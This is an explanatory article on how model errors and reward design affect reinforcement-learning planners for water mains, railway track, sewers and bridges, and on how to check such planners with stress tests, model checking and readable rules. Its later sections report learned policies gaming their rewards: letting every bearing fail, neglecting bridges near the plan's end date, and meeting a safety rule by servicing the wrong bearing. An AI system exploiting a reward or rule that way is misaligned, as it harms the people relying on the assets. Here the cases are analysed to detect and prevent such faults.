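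The size of the model's error matters less than whether the estimate and the true value fall on the same side of the threshold. If the model gives 0.1 percent and the true value is 0.4 percent, the fourfold error costs nothing, because deferring is right either way. If the model gives 0.45 percent and the true value is 0.55 percent, the decision is wrong but costs only half a unit. Overestimates can also cost money. If the model gives 0.8 percent and the true value is 0.3 percent, the utility renews too early and loses 2 units per main.

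Under a fixed budget, the planner has to rank the mains. Say a utility has ten iron mains and ten plastic ones, can afford ten renewals, and loses 1,000 units each time a main fails. The model gives each iron main a 0.6 percent chance of failing this year and each plastic main 0.4 percent, so the planner renews the iron mains. If every probability is actually twice as high, failures will cost more than the utility expects, but the same ten renewals are still the best use of the money. If only the plastic mains are worse than modelled, at 1.2 percent, the planner has renewed the wrong ten. The expected failure cost for the year is then 120 units, when renewing the plastic mains instead would have reduced it to 60.

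A uniform error can still change a ranking that counts benefits other than avoided failures. Suppose renewing one main avoids 3 units of failure cost and 4 units of water-quality problems, while renewing another avoids 6 units of failure cost and nothing else. The first main ranks higher, by 7 to 6. If all failure probabilities double, the second ranks higher, by 12 to 10.

### Wrong numbers, wrong structure and a changing world

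These are all parameter errors, in which the model has the right form but contains a wrong number. A structural error is a mistake in the form itself, such as a missing failure mode. The two can call for opposite decisions. Suppose the main in the first example has a true failure probability of 0.8 percent a year, of which 0.5 percentage points come from excavator strikes that the model leaves out. A new main would be just as exposed to excavators, so renewal would prevent only the 0.3 percent that comes from corrosion, and deferring is right after all. An analyst who saw the extra failures and raised the corrosion rate would make the planner renew mains when it should defer.

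A model can also leave out causes of failure that assets share. In the Virginia network, Hampton loses its connection to the south if three particular bridges fail. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. If half of each bridge's risk comes from a flood that would destroy all three, the chance is about one in 200. Each bridge's failure rate is the same in both cases, so checking the bridges one by one would not reveal the shared risk.

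The Markov assumption ignores an asset's history, including past repairs, and this can also be a structural error. Buchholz, Dohndorf and Scheftelowitsch, in *Time-Based Maintenance Models under Uncertainty*, point out that real components often don't fit the assumption, and use phase-type distributions, which split a state into hidden phases. If an asset stays in good condition for ten years on average, a model with no memory gives an 18 percent chance that it declines within the first two years. A model with five successive phases averaging two years each has the same ten-year mean but gives a 0.4 percent chance. The two models would lead an agency to schedule a new asset's first inspection at very different times.

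Conditions can also change after an agency fits its model. *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the load on Switzerland's railways has grown by about 70 percent in 30 years. At the same pace, it would grow by another 56 percent over a 25-year plan. Heavier traffic or a changing climate could gradually raise a failure probability. If that probability started at 0.3 percent and grew by 4 percent a year, it would cross the 0.5 percent threshold after about 13 years.

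The threshold itself depends on prices. If the price of renewal rises by 3 percent during the year, deferring a 100-unit job saves about 2 units instead of 5. The threshold then falls to about 0.2 percent, so a main with a failure probability of 0.3 percent is worth renewing now.

### Parameter error on Swiss railway track

*POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed test of parameter error in a learned maintenance planner. The study, carried out with Swiss Federal Railways, concerns the ground beneath the track, which distorts the rails when it weakens. A measuring vehicle recorded the shape of the rails twice a year between 2008 and 2018. The researchers used these measurements to calculate a "fractal value", which describes how rough the track is over wavelengths of 25 to 70 metres and imperfectly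 indicates damage to the ground below.

Their POMDP has four hidden conditions. Every six months, the railway can do nothing, tamp the track (use a machine to pack the stones under it) for 50 units, or replace the track and its foundation for 2,050 to 4,050. Each half-year also has a condition cost, from 100 units in the best condition to 8,000 in the worst. The costs came from discussions with the railway, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the condition costs, which include delays and derailment risk, are hard to quantify.

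The data consist of 62 time series, each with 20 measurements and a record of any work done. This is too little data to estimate every transition probability precisely, so the researchers used Bayesian inference. They began with a prior distribution that favours decline when nobody does any work and improvement after a repair. Combining this prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameters is. They drew 12,000 sets from the posterior, each a complete model of how the track ages, how it responds to repairs and how its condition affects the measurements.

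Ordinary training would use a single model, with every parameter at its posterior average. In domain randomization, the program draws a new set of parameters, θ, for each simulated 25-year history, and the learning algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

minimise over π: average over θ of cost(π, θ)

The resulting policy may not be the best for any single θ, but it should do well across the plausible ones.

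The researchers then tested the policies in 100,000 simulated histories, again with parameters drawn from the posterior. They also tested QMDP, a simpler method based on dynamic programming. QMDP values each action as if the true condition will be known from the next step onwards, then averages those values over the current belief. This means it assigns no value to gathering information, but that is not a drawback here because the measuring vehicle runs anyway. The robust version also averages over the 12,000 parameter sets.

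| Policy | Average cost | Worst trial |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, without domain randomization | 14,901 | 205,100 |
| Learned, with domain randomization | 14,648 | 168,600 |
| Robust QMDP | 14,526 | 197,050 |
| Best policy if the condition were visible | 13,374 | 190,450 |

Domain randomization cut the average cost by 253 units, or 1.7 percent. About 5,000 units of every total are unavoidable because even perfect track costs 100 units each half-year. The saving is 2.6 percent of the rest. The standard errors are just under 40 units, so the improvement is clear within the simulator. Robust QMDP cost slightly less than the randomized policy, but the randomized policy's training settings were tuned with only a small search, and a larger one might improve it.

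The worst trials are harder to interpret. A cost of 205,100 equals that of more than 12 years in the worst condition, so a railway would want to avoid it. But each figure comes from one history in 100,000. The policy that is given the true condition had a higher cost in its worst trial than the randomized one, which suggests that luck plays a large part. The average of the worst 1,000 histories would be a steadier measure.

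The 2022 paper helps explain why the gain in average cost is small. When the track's condition is observed and is the second-worst, the best action under average parameters is replacement. Accounting for all 12,000 parameter sets changes the best action to tamping, which lowers the average cost from 13,493 to 13,377. But when the condition is hidden, the policy based on average parameters cost 14,478 and the robust policy cost 14,526, a difference well within the random error.

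The deferral example shows how a plan based on averages can do so well. If an agency thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the failure probability is 0.3 percent and a 30 percent chance that it is 0.8 percent, the average is 0.45 percent. Deferring gains half a unit on average, the same as if the probability were known to be 0.45 percent, because only the average matters for a one-year choice. Over many years the probabilities multiply, so the spread can matter too, but it mattered little in the Swiss case.

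Planning with one arbitrary set of plausible parameters was much riskier. Arcieri and colleagues tried five sets from the posterior, and the resulting policies cost between 14,590 and 16,497. The worst cost more than tamping every six months regardless of the track's condition (16,072).

Some of the learned planner's extra cost did not come from model error. When tested on exactly the average parameters it had trained with, the planner still cost 14,677, compared with 14,374 for QMDP. That gap of about 300 units is larger than the 253-unit gain from domain randomization. The researchers trained each planner from only two random starts, so it is hard to say how much of that gain would appear in another pair of runs.

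The study did not test structural error, because the test parameters came from the same posterior as the training parameters. Each of the 100,000 histories has four conditions, constant rates for 25 years and a single stretch of track that ages independently of its neighbours. The 2022 paper lists changing rates and links between nearby tracks as possible extensions, and notes that changing rates would need much more data. It also reports that the data came from tracks that needed maintenance in 2019. If those tracks aged faster than the rest of the network, the whole posterior is biased, and drawing more samples from it won't correct the bias.

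### Training with one ageing formula and testing with another

In *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Degradation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues (2024) changed the form of the deterioration model between training and testing. They used inspection records from Breda in the Netherlands, which has 25,727 sewer pipes, and fitted three models to the same group of concrete pipes. Each model uses a different formula for the hazard rate, the rate at which pipe in a given state gets worse. This rate is constant in the exponential model but can change with age in the Gompertz and Weibull models.

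The researchers trained one planner, Agent-E, in a simulator with exponential ageing and another, Agent-G, in one with Gompertz ageing, then tested both in a simulator with Weibull ageing. In the test, each planner received the pipe's actual condition in the Weibull simulator and forecasts from the ageing model it was trained with. A real planner would likewise keep using its own forecasts even if the pipes aged differently.

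The test covers a single 40-metre pipe with no shared budget. Every six months, the planner can do nothing, do maintenance or replace the pipe for €24,560. A failure carries a penalty of €100,000. The average costs over 100 simulations, in thousands of euros, were:

| Policy | New pipe | 25 years old | 50 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (exponential) | 51.3 | 116.5 | 156.8 |
| Agent-G (Gompertz) | 39.7 | 78.7 | 127.1 |
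| Rules based on condition | 51.3 | 112.3 | 110.7 |
| Maintenance every 10 years | 42.5 | 78.9 | 159.8 |
| Replacement after failure | 48.6 | 135.8 | 165.7 |

Agent-E's plans cost more than Agent-G's at every pipe age, by 48 percent for a 25-year-old pipe. Agent-E only replaced pipes and did no maintenance. It was trained with a constant hazard rate, under which an old pipe segment is no more likely to get worse than a new one in the same condition, so training did not reward more maintenance as pipes aged.

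These averages are rough because costs vary enormously between simulations. The gap between the two agents is about 2.7 times its standard error for the 25-year-old pipe, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference, but only about 1.1 times for the new pipe. For the 25-year-old pipe, Agent-G's lead over maintenance every ten years is negligible. Untuned condition-based rules were cheapest for 50-year-old pipes, but that lead could also be due to chance.

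Changing the formula is a structural test, but a mild one. All three models describe the same inspections and cover only surface damage. They treat each metre of pipe as independent of the next, and they assume maintenance always returns moderate or severe damage to the second-best level, however often crews have patched the pipe before. Agent-G relies on frequent maintenance, so it might do worse in a test where each successive patch wore out faster.

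The fitted models also give different failure rates for new pipes. In the Weibull model, 0.64 percent of one-metre segments have already failed at age zero, against 0.016 percent in the Gompertz model. A new pipe with 40 independent segments therefore has a 23 percent chance of starting with a failure in the Weibull model and a 0.6 percent chance in the Gompertz model. The two curves fit the inspections about equally well overall, so models that fit well on average can still give very different probabilities for a rare and expensive event.

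### Planning for the worst plausible model

Domain randomization looks for a low average cost. A robust MDP is stricter and looks for the policy whose cost is lowest under the worst model in a set U of plausible ones:

minimise over π: the largest cost(π, θ) for any θ in U

In the deferral example, suppose the plausible range for the failure probability is 0.3 to 0.8 percent. A robust planner renews the main because deferring loses 3 units at 0.8 percent. If the probability is actually 0.3 percent, renewing is 2 units worse than deferring. Renewing is better on average only if the agency puts the chance of the higher figure above 40 percent, but a robust planner doesn't use that chance.

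In *Robust Maintenance Policies for Markovian Systems under Model Uncertainty*, Kuhn and Madanat (2005) applied this idea to one lane-mile of road. They let every transition probability differ from its original estimate by up to an "uncertainty level" between 0 and 1. Faster deterioration always costs more, so finding the worst case only requires shifting as much probability towards worse conditions as the limit allows. With an uncertainty level of 0.1, an original 8.9 percent chance of decline becomes 18.9 percent in the worst case.

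| Uncertainty level | Worst-case cost, ordinary policy | Worst-case cost, robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 80 |
| 1.0 | 162 | 80 |

The usual objection to robust policies is that they are too cautious, and this study gives a good example. At an uncertainty level of 0.5, the robust policy lays two inches of new asphalt every year on a road already in perfect condition. That apparently keeps the road perfect under any model in the set, which would explain why the cost stays at 80 as the uncertainty grows. At the study's price of $3.81 a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly resurfacing comes to 80. If so, the agency would pay about 80 even if the original model were right, whereas ordinary maintenance would have cost 13.

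Kuhn and Madanat accept that treating nature as a permanent opponent can be too expensive. One remedy they suggest is to rule out impossible transitions, so that the worst case can't include a type of decline that never happens. Another is the Hurwicz criterion, which scores a policy by

β · (best-case cost) + (1 − β) · (worst-case cost)

where β is an optimism level between 0 and 1. With an uncertainty level of 0.6, a β of only 0.15 is enough to replace the yearly asphalt on a perfect road with routine maintenance. The weakness of this approach is that β is a matter of taste, and no inspection record can show what it should be.

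A better answer to the objection is to use data to decide how large the set of plausible models should be. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) construct a confidence region for the model and choose the policy with the best worst case inside it. If the region is set at 95 percent confidence, the policy performs at least as well as its calculated worst case with the same confidence. As records accumulate, the region shrinks, and the policy gives up less performance to guard against model error.

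In their network study, *Model Uncertainty and the Management of a System of Infrastructure Facilities* (2005), Kuhn and Madanat use pavement data to justify large uncertainty levels, of 0.6 or more. They report standard errors of 0.22 to 0.35 for estimated transition probabilities. But their uncertainty set allows every probability to be at its worst at the same time, which is much less likely than any single one being that far off. They acknowledge that their definition ignores correlations between the errors.

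The network study also shows when a robust plan is worth its extra cost. It covers five years of work on 10,000 square yards of road, with a budget of $25,000 a year, and any money left over at the end of a year is lost. If the road decays much faster than expected, the ordinary plan spends too little in the first years. At uncertainty levels above 0.8, it can't keep every section out of the unusable state in the worst case, while the robust plan can. The robust plan cost more when the original model was right, but this extra cost was smaller than its saving in the worst case. Spending too little early would be less risky for an agency that can borrow or carry money over.

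Most of this work assumes that the set of candidate models contains the true one, but a structural error can make that assumption false. *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems* (Kim, 2016) considers a decision-maker who fears that the Bayesian model itself may be wrong, and looks for maintenance policies that work well even then. Such methods can protect against moderate departures from the model, but they should not be expected to find a cause of failure that the model leaves out, such as the fracture of one eyebar.

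### Correcting the model along the way

An adaptive policy uses new inspections to correct the model. Durango and Madanat proposed one for roads in *Optimal maintenance and repair policies in infrastructure management*. Their planner keeps a probability for each of several deterioration rates, such as slow, medium and fast, and updates these probabilities when new condition data arrive.

An even simpler method is to count how many assets decline. If an agency has seen N assets in a given state with a given treatment, and n of them declined within a year, the new estimate of the probability of decline is n/N. An expert's initial guess can count as a number of imaginary observations. For example, if an expert's estimate of 8.9 percent has the weight of 100 observations, and 10 of the next 50 assets decline, the updated estimate is (8.9 + 10)/150, or 12.6 percent, compared with 20 percent from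 the new data alone.

A utility with more assets can detect a wrong failure probability sooner. With 1,000 similar mains, 8 failures in a single year favour an annual failure probability of 0.8 percent over 0.3 percent by about 17 to 1. With 50 mains, a utility would need 20 years to collect the same evidence, and would bear the cost of its wrong model throughout.

An adaptive planner also learns nothing about treatments it never chooses. If the model underestimates how well a treatment works, the planner avoids it and the error goes uncorrected. *Adaptive Optimization and Systematic Probing of Infrastructure System Maintenance Policies* (Madanat, Park and Kuhn, 2006) therefore adds "probing", in which the planner sometimes chooses an action that seems inferior to find out how well it works. That may be acceptable for two kinds of road surface, but few people would want an agency to leave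 a cracked girder unrepaired as an experiment.

In *Comparing Adaptive and Robust Strategies for Maintenance, Repair, and Rehabilitation Optimization*, Kuhn and Madanat tested adaptive and robust planning on simulated road networks that decayed faster or more slowly than the planner first assumed. Robust planning with a fairly large uncertainty level cost much less than adaptive planning when roads decayed faster than assumed, but robust planning wasted money on unnecessary work when they decayed more slowly. When the planner assumed a medium rate and the true rate was slow, the cheapest strategy tested was to keep planning for the medium rate without updating it.

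That last result reflects a poor design choice, because the adaptive planners discarded their initial estimates as soon as data arrived and then relied on small samples. Kuhn and Madanat suggest giving the initial estimates some weight, as in the 12.6 percent example, and combining the two approaches. A planner could start with a cautious range of models and narrow it as inspections come in. It would still be estimating the parameters of an assumed model, so it would need a separate check on the model's structure, such as an alarm triggered by failures that are unlikely under every model in the range.

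### A stress test for the simulator

An agency can measure its exposure to these errors before it relies on a plan. A stress test changes the simulator on purpose and records what happens to the policy. It could go as follows:

1. Freeze the learned policy and the baseline policy. Both can still react to simulated inspections, but nobody retrains or retunes them.
2. Change one assumption at a time, by an amount that some evidence supports. Posterior samples and rival fits, like the three sewer models, give ranges for deterioration rates. Engineers and old failure reports can suggest shared causes and missing failure modes. Trends in traffic, weather and bids belong on the list too.
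3. Run both policies through the same simulated futures in each changed simulator, then repeat with plausible combinations, such as faster decay together with higher prices.
4. Solve or retrain the planner in each changed simulator, to find out what it could have achieved with the right model.
5. Report the changes in cost, in risk and in the list of funded projects.

The fourth step separates bad news from bad planning. If all pipes fail twice as often, costs will rise under any plan. The part that a better model could have prevented is

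avoidable loss = cost of the frozen policy − cost of the best policy found

with both costs measured in the changed simulator.

The network has ten iron and ten plastic mains, few enough to work out the figures by hand. The plan renews the ten iron mains, and new mains don't fail during the year except where stated in the table. The cost columns show the expected cost of failures for the year, and the risk column shows the chance of three or more failures under the original plan.

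| Change to the simulator | Cost, original plan | Cost, best plan | Risk | Renewals that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 1 in 130,000 | None |
| All failure rates double | 80 | 80 | 1 in 17,000 | None |
| Plastic fails three times as often | 120 | 60 | 1 in 5,100 | All ten |
| Renewal prices rise by 25% | 52 | 52 | 1 in 58,000 | Two dropped |
| Half of iron failures come from excavators, before and after renewal | 70 | 60 | 1 in 21,000 | All ten |
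| Plastic mains fail only in a storm that breaks all ten | 40 | 40 | 1 in 250 | None |

A report on average cost alone would miss the effect of the storm, which leaves the expected cost at 40 but makes a year with several failures more than 500 times as likely. The list of projects is also useful because in the excavator case every renewal changes, even though the avoidable loss is only 10 units. That may not matter much to the finance department, but an engineer who has to defend the choice of streets should know how easily it could have been different.

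Repeated training runs can produce different policies, as Koutas and colleagues found, so some of the changes in a learned planner's project list will come from the training itself. Before the stress tests, the agency should therefore retrain the planner several times in the unchanged simulator and count how many projects change. If a fifth of the list changes across these runs, the agency should use that as the baseline for the stress tests.

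Finally, the agency can increase each change gradually until the project list shifts or the baseline policy becomes cheaper. In the example, the plastic mains should come ahead of the iron ones only if they fail at more than 0.6 percent a year, one and a half times the modelled rate. The utility can then check the plastic mains' failure rate in its break records before it commits the money.

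## Can unsafe behaviour be found before the policy is used?

A planner can behave badly even in an entirely correct simulator, because it is trained to maximise a score that may not measure what the agency wants. Researchers can find some of this behaviour in advance by examining the reward and the learned policy.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, trained planners to maintain six machine bearings that share one repair crew. Each working bearing costs 1 unit per time step to run, a service costs 25 units, and each failure carries a penalty, which the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000. With penalties up to 5,000, deep Q-learning let all six bearings fail in every run. Bearings wear out in hours and bridges in decades, but a bridge model could easily contain the same mistake.

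Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting made distant failures negligible, though they call this plausible but unproven. Discounting can't be the whole explanation, because a repair made just before a failure avoids a penalty that is hardly discounted. Their cost formula can also favour failure, because it assigns no running cost to a failed bearing and leaves out the value of the work a running bearing does. Without maintenance, the six bearings run for 7,534 steps in total, so the total cost is 7,534 units plus six penalties, which is exactly what the paper reports for deep Q-learning. A conventional search method that forbids failures kept all six running for the full 8,000 steps, at a cost of 49,176 units. Letting every bearing fail therefore has a lower cost whenever the penalty per failure is below about 6,900 units. A bridge planner would have a similar incentive if a closed bridge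 needed no more maintenance and the reward left out drivers' detours.

Averages can hide a single bad part. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, describe a steel bridge by the share of its girder length in each of four condition states. Its yearly chance of failure is

p = s₁·p₁ + s₂·p₂ + s₃·p₃ + s₄·p₄

where s is the share in each state and p₁ to p₄ are the chances if all the girders were in that state. These range from about 1 in 75,000 in state 1 to 1 in 160 in state 4. If 90 percent of the girder length is like new and 10 percent is in state 4, the formula gives about 1 in 1,600. But if the bridge is only as strong as its worst girder, the chance is 1 in 160. At the study's failure cost of 100,000 units, the expected loss is 63 units a year in the first case and 621 in the second, while a repair costs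 100. Which figure is closer depends on how well the other girders can take over the load.

A fixed end date rewards a planner for neglecting maintenance in the last few years, so the Virginia study added an end-of-plan charge. Moayyedi and Yang instead plan over 200 years. At their 3 percent discount rate, the last year counts for less than 0.3 percent of the first, so they don't need to estimate what a bridge is worth at the end. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an infinite horizon, so the planner's state no longer includes time. But its discount factor of 0.8 reduces a cost ten steps away to 11 percent of its value, so a planner can still neglect the future even without an end date.

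### An exact check on three bridges

In the three-bridge study published in March 2026, Gross found that a maintenance planner neglected its bridges near the end date. The study demonstrates COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with probabilistic model checking. This kind of checking calculates the exact probability of an event in a model instead of estimating it from simulations.

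The three bridges start with ratings of 7, 8 or 9, and a bridge fails when its rating reaches 0. Every year for 20 years, each bridge gets no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or a replacement, at a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 4 units. The bridges share a budget of 10 units every four years, and unspent money is lost. For each year that all three survive, the reward is 1 minus a twelfth of the amount spent. Gross trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated histories.

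Once the policy is fixed, each state has only one action, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance decides what comes next. The probability x(s) of eventually reaching failure from state s then satisfies

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action, x is 1 once a bridge has failed, and x is 0 if all three reach year 20. The checker can work backwards from the last year. For example, if a bridge has a 30 percent chance of failing in each of the last two years and the policy leaves it alone, x is 0.3 in the last year and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, the year before.

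COOL-MC builds only the states that the policy can reach. For the failure question, it built 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full MDP, and the check took 51 seconds.

| Event within 20 years | Learned policy | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0% |
| A bridge falls to a rating of 2 or lower | 11.9% | 0% |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 0% |

The last column comes from checking the full MDP. A better policy could have kept every bridge out of poor condition for the whole 20 years on the same budget, so the learned policy caused these failures, not a shortage of money.

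Gross then changed the year that the policy received as input, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years. The bridges kept ageing normally, but the failure probability rose to 7.5 percent. A remark in the paper suggests that setting the input to the other four-year periods left the probability unchanged, which would point to the end date as the cause.

This happens because a collapse in the third year forfeits many years of reward, while one in the nineteenth forfeits at most one. In the final year the reward is always zero, so a collapse scores the same as a successful repair. To avoid this, an agency could always set the planner's year input to 0, but every bridge in training had a rating of at least 7 in year 0, so the planner was never trained on a badly worn bridge with that input.

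The study also measured how strongly a small change in each input affects the network's output. The year had the largest effect, followed by the position in the budget period and the condition of bridge 1. When only bridge 2 was in bad condition, the condition of bridge 1 ranked first. When only bridge 3 was in bad condition, its condition ranked sixth out of seven inputs. Gross calls this a structural bias towards bridge 1.

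The network's high sensitivity to bridge 1's rating is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of harm. The three bridges are not identical in the model, so some unequal treatment may be correct. When Gross replaced bridge 1's exact rating with one of three coarse grades, the failure probability barely changed, from 3.547 to 3.542 percent. A more direct test would put bridge 3 in bad condition and record whether the policy repairs it.

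These probabilities are exact only for the model, which assumes perfect inspections and uses mostly invented deterioration rates, although those for ratings 4 to 7 come from an earlier study of bridge cables. The results also describe one network trained from one random seed, and another training run could produce a network with a higher or lower failure rate. The 3.55 percent therefore can't be used as an estimate for real bridges. The end-date problem is more likely to appear elsewhere, because it results from a reward that other planners could also use.

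### Was the policy careful with money?

Gross also reports that the policy has about a one in a million chance of ever emptying its budget, and describes its spending as conservative. The paper does not discuss a less favourable explanation that is also consistent with the model's published rules.

The event that COOL-MC measured is a balance of exactly zero. The policy's commonest choice, in 33.6 percent of reachable states, is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, which costs 4 units. The budget averages 2.5 units a year. When the policy chooses work that it can't afford, the simulator substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which by the paper's labels should be no work on any bridge. A policy that made its commonest choice every year would produce this:

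| Year of budget period | Balance | Cost of chosen work | Work done | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | As chosen | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | As chosen | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | None | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | None | 10, after the new budget arrives |

The policy tries to overspend in two of the four years, and the bridges get no work in those years, but the balance never reaches zero. (If the simulator let the fourth year's work draw on the new money, the next period would start at 6, and the balance still wouldn't reach zero.) A near-zero probability of an empty budget is therefore not evidence that the policy spends prudently.

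Gross's other budget tests have the same weakness. With a budget of 9 or 11 units, making the most common choice for two years leaves 1 or 3 units, so the balance again doesn't reach zero. The paper also reports that the policy never chooses to leave all three bridges alone. But it describes its action labels as recording the network's choice, so they probably don't show when the simulator replaced that choice with no work.

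This evidence doesn't prove that the policy overspends. The 33.6 percent counts states, however unlikely, rather than years, so the policy may still switch to cheaper work when money is short. COOL-MC could settle this by calculating the probability that the policy ever chooses work that costs more than the money available, and the average amount spent in each period.

### When the network is too large to check

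If each bridge has ten possible ratings, three bridges have 1,000 combinations of conditions and ten bridges have ten billion, before counting the year and the budget. Building only the reachable states made Gross's model five to six times smaller, but each added bridge multiplies the number of combinations by ten. *InfraLib* (2024), a simulation framework for infrastructure planning, includes a benchmark with 100,000 components. COOL-MC also needs a finite list of states, so it can't directly check a planner that works from beliefs.

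Gross suggests using a small model to find faults in policies trained on larger ones, which seems sensible for faults such as end-date neglect. Finding no faults in a three-bridge model would be much less informative, because a model that small can't show what happens when hundreds of urgent repairs compete for the same budget.

Ordinary simulation works at any scale if the event is common enough. To estimate a probability p with a standard error of r times its value, the number of independent histories needed is

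N = (1 − p) / (p · r²)

Estimating Gross's failure probability of 3.55 percent with a 10 percent error would have required only about 2,700 histories, whereas estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with the same error would require 100 million.

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of simulated histories needed by making the unlikely steps more common and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a collapse requires three independent events, each with a 1 percent chance. If the simulator raises each chance to 50 percent, one history in eight ends in collapse, and each collapse gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The weighted average is still one in a million, but about 700 histories are enough to estimate it with a 10 percent error. The analyst has to know which events to make more common. If most collapses come from a flood whose probability the simulator did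 not raise, the 700 histories will probably contain no flood, and the estimate will be far too low.

A search program can look for dangerous combinations of events that nobody has listed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to control the random events in a simulator and look for the most likely sequence that makes the tested system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) guides the search by penalising each unsuccessful attempt according to how far it ended from a failure. For bridges, that distance could be measured by the lowest rating any bridge reached.

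In the Florida deterioration table, for example, an element left alone has a probability of 0.064 × 0.080 × 0.089, or about 1 in 2,200, of going from state 1 to state 4 in three years. Among 10,000 elements in state 1, about five would decline this way. A planner that inspected each element every four years could miss the whole decline.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a simple simulator first and then adapted them to a detailed one. Across several case studies, this took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. Their work concerns autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, so it is still only a reasonable guess that the method would help with maintenance. Any failure sequence the search finds proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, with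 at least that sequence's probability. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

### Policies short enough to read

Moayyedi and Yang avoid part of the problem by training a policy that people can read. They start with a decision tree of 1,023 yes-or-no questions, but let every answer be partly yes and partly no, so that the usual training methods work. During training they gradually make the answers sharper and penalise unnecessary questions. Pruning then left a single question:

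repair if 5.72·s₁ − 0.663·s₂ ≤ 3.88, otherwise do routine maintenance

As before, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of girder length in the two best states. In the simulator, this readable rule cost 1,594 units per element over 200 years, about 3.5 percent more than the 1,541 for a neural network. In a second set of tests, the rule cost 1,591, while two conventional methods cost 1,759 and 2,133.

A rule this short can be checked by hand, and doing so shows that it mistakenly gives some bridges in worse condition a weaker treatment. If 70 percent of the girder length is like new and the rest is in state 2, the left side is 3.81 and the bridge gets a repair. If the rest is in state 4, the worst state, the left side is 4.00 and the bridge gets only routine maintenance, which in this model does nothing for girders in state 4. Moayyedi and Yang don't mention this case, and it affects only a narrow range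 of conditions, so it has little effect on the average cost. Finding the same fault in the neural network, which has 4,745 parameters, would have taken luck or a systematic search.

They warn that their policies depend on the simulator's assumptions and may not be suitable for real use until bridge owners have vetted those assumptions.

### Rules that override the policy

An agency can also add a fixed rule that overrides the policy. Moayyedi and Yang, for example, test a rule that requires rehabilitating any bridge with more than 10 percent of its girder length in state 4. The rule would apply to the bridge in the last example, and in their tests it lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561. That improvement is about the size of the random error if the policies with and without the rule faced different starting conditions, but the rule at least did not appear to make the results worse.

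The bearing study shows how a badly written rule can fail. Lee and colleagues barred the planner from doing nothing while any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. With this rule and the lowest penalty, deep Q-learning still lost five of the six bearings and cost 33,703 units, more than four times as much as before. That total exactly matches the cost of a policy that services the longest-lived bearing 853 times and lets the other five fail. The paper does not report which bearings the crew serviced, so this explanation is an inference from the costs. But the rule would allow it, because the crew can comply by servicing any bearing, not just the one in danger.

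The other learning method in the study, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), did better with the rule. With a penalty of 1,000, its average number of failures fell from 5.1 to 2.3, but its cost more than doubled. With a penalty of 5,000, all three training runs avoided all failures when serviced bearings aged exactly as before, but not when their new lifetimes were uncertain.

The search method that forbids failures had none under either assumption, but it used accurate estimates of each bearing's remaining life. Lee and colleagues point out that a real system wouldn't have these. The search also took about 90 minutes to plan one simulated history, while the learned policies took about 10 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for yearly decisions about bridges, but the search would become much slower with more assets.

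A shield, a more general version of a hard rule, is a separate program that checks each action against a written specification and overrides unsafe ones. The agency still has to decide which action to substitute. Gross's simulator keeps spending within budget by overriding unaffordable work, but it may then neglect all three bridges. It would be safer to substitute the most urgent part of the planned work that the budget can cover. The agency should also test the planner and its rules together, because a mandatory repair leaves less money for everything else.

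### Training the planner again

Most of these checks examine one trained network, but Koutas and colleagues found that retraining can produce a different policy with a similar average cost. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) reports the same for a sepsis planner, whose retrained copies differed considerably in how they used drugs that raise blood pressure. The copies differed more when the objective was longer-term, which is a bad sign for long-term maintenance planning.

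Small numbers of runs can also make one method look better than another by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that even averages over several seeds can mislead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), later work on a set of video games found that comparisons based on five runs per game would make a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

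In the sewershed study, 14 of 100 runs were poor. At that rate, an agency with three copies would have a 64 percent chance of seeing no poor run, and it would need 20 copies to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Trained copies can all agree on a bad policy. In the bearing study, deep Q-learning gave identical results for all three seeds at most penalty levels because every copy had learned to do no maintenance. Disagreement is more useful because it helps engineers choose which decisions to check first. If 18 of 20 copies renew one bridge and only 11 renew another, engineers can examine the second decision first.

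### When an explanation is correct and the decision is wrong

Moayyedi and Yang call a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, and explainable if someone has to summarise its reasoning afterwards. Their one-question tree is interpretable, while Gross's study ranks the inputs to explain a network that people cannot understand directly.

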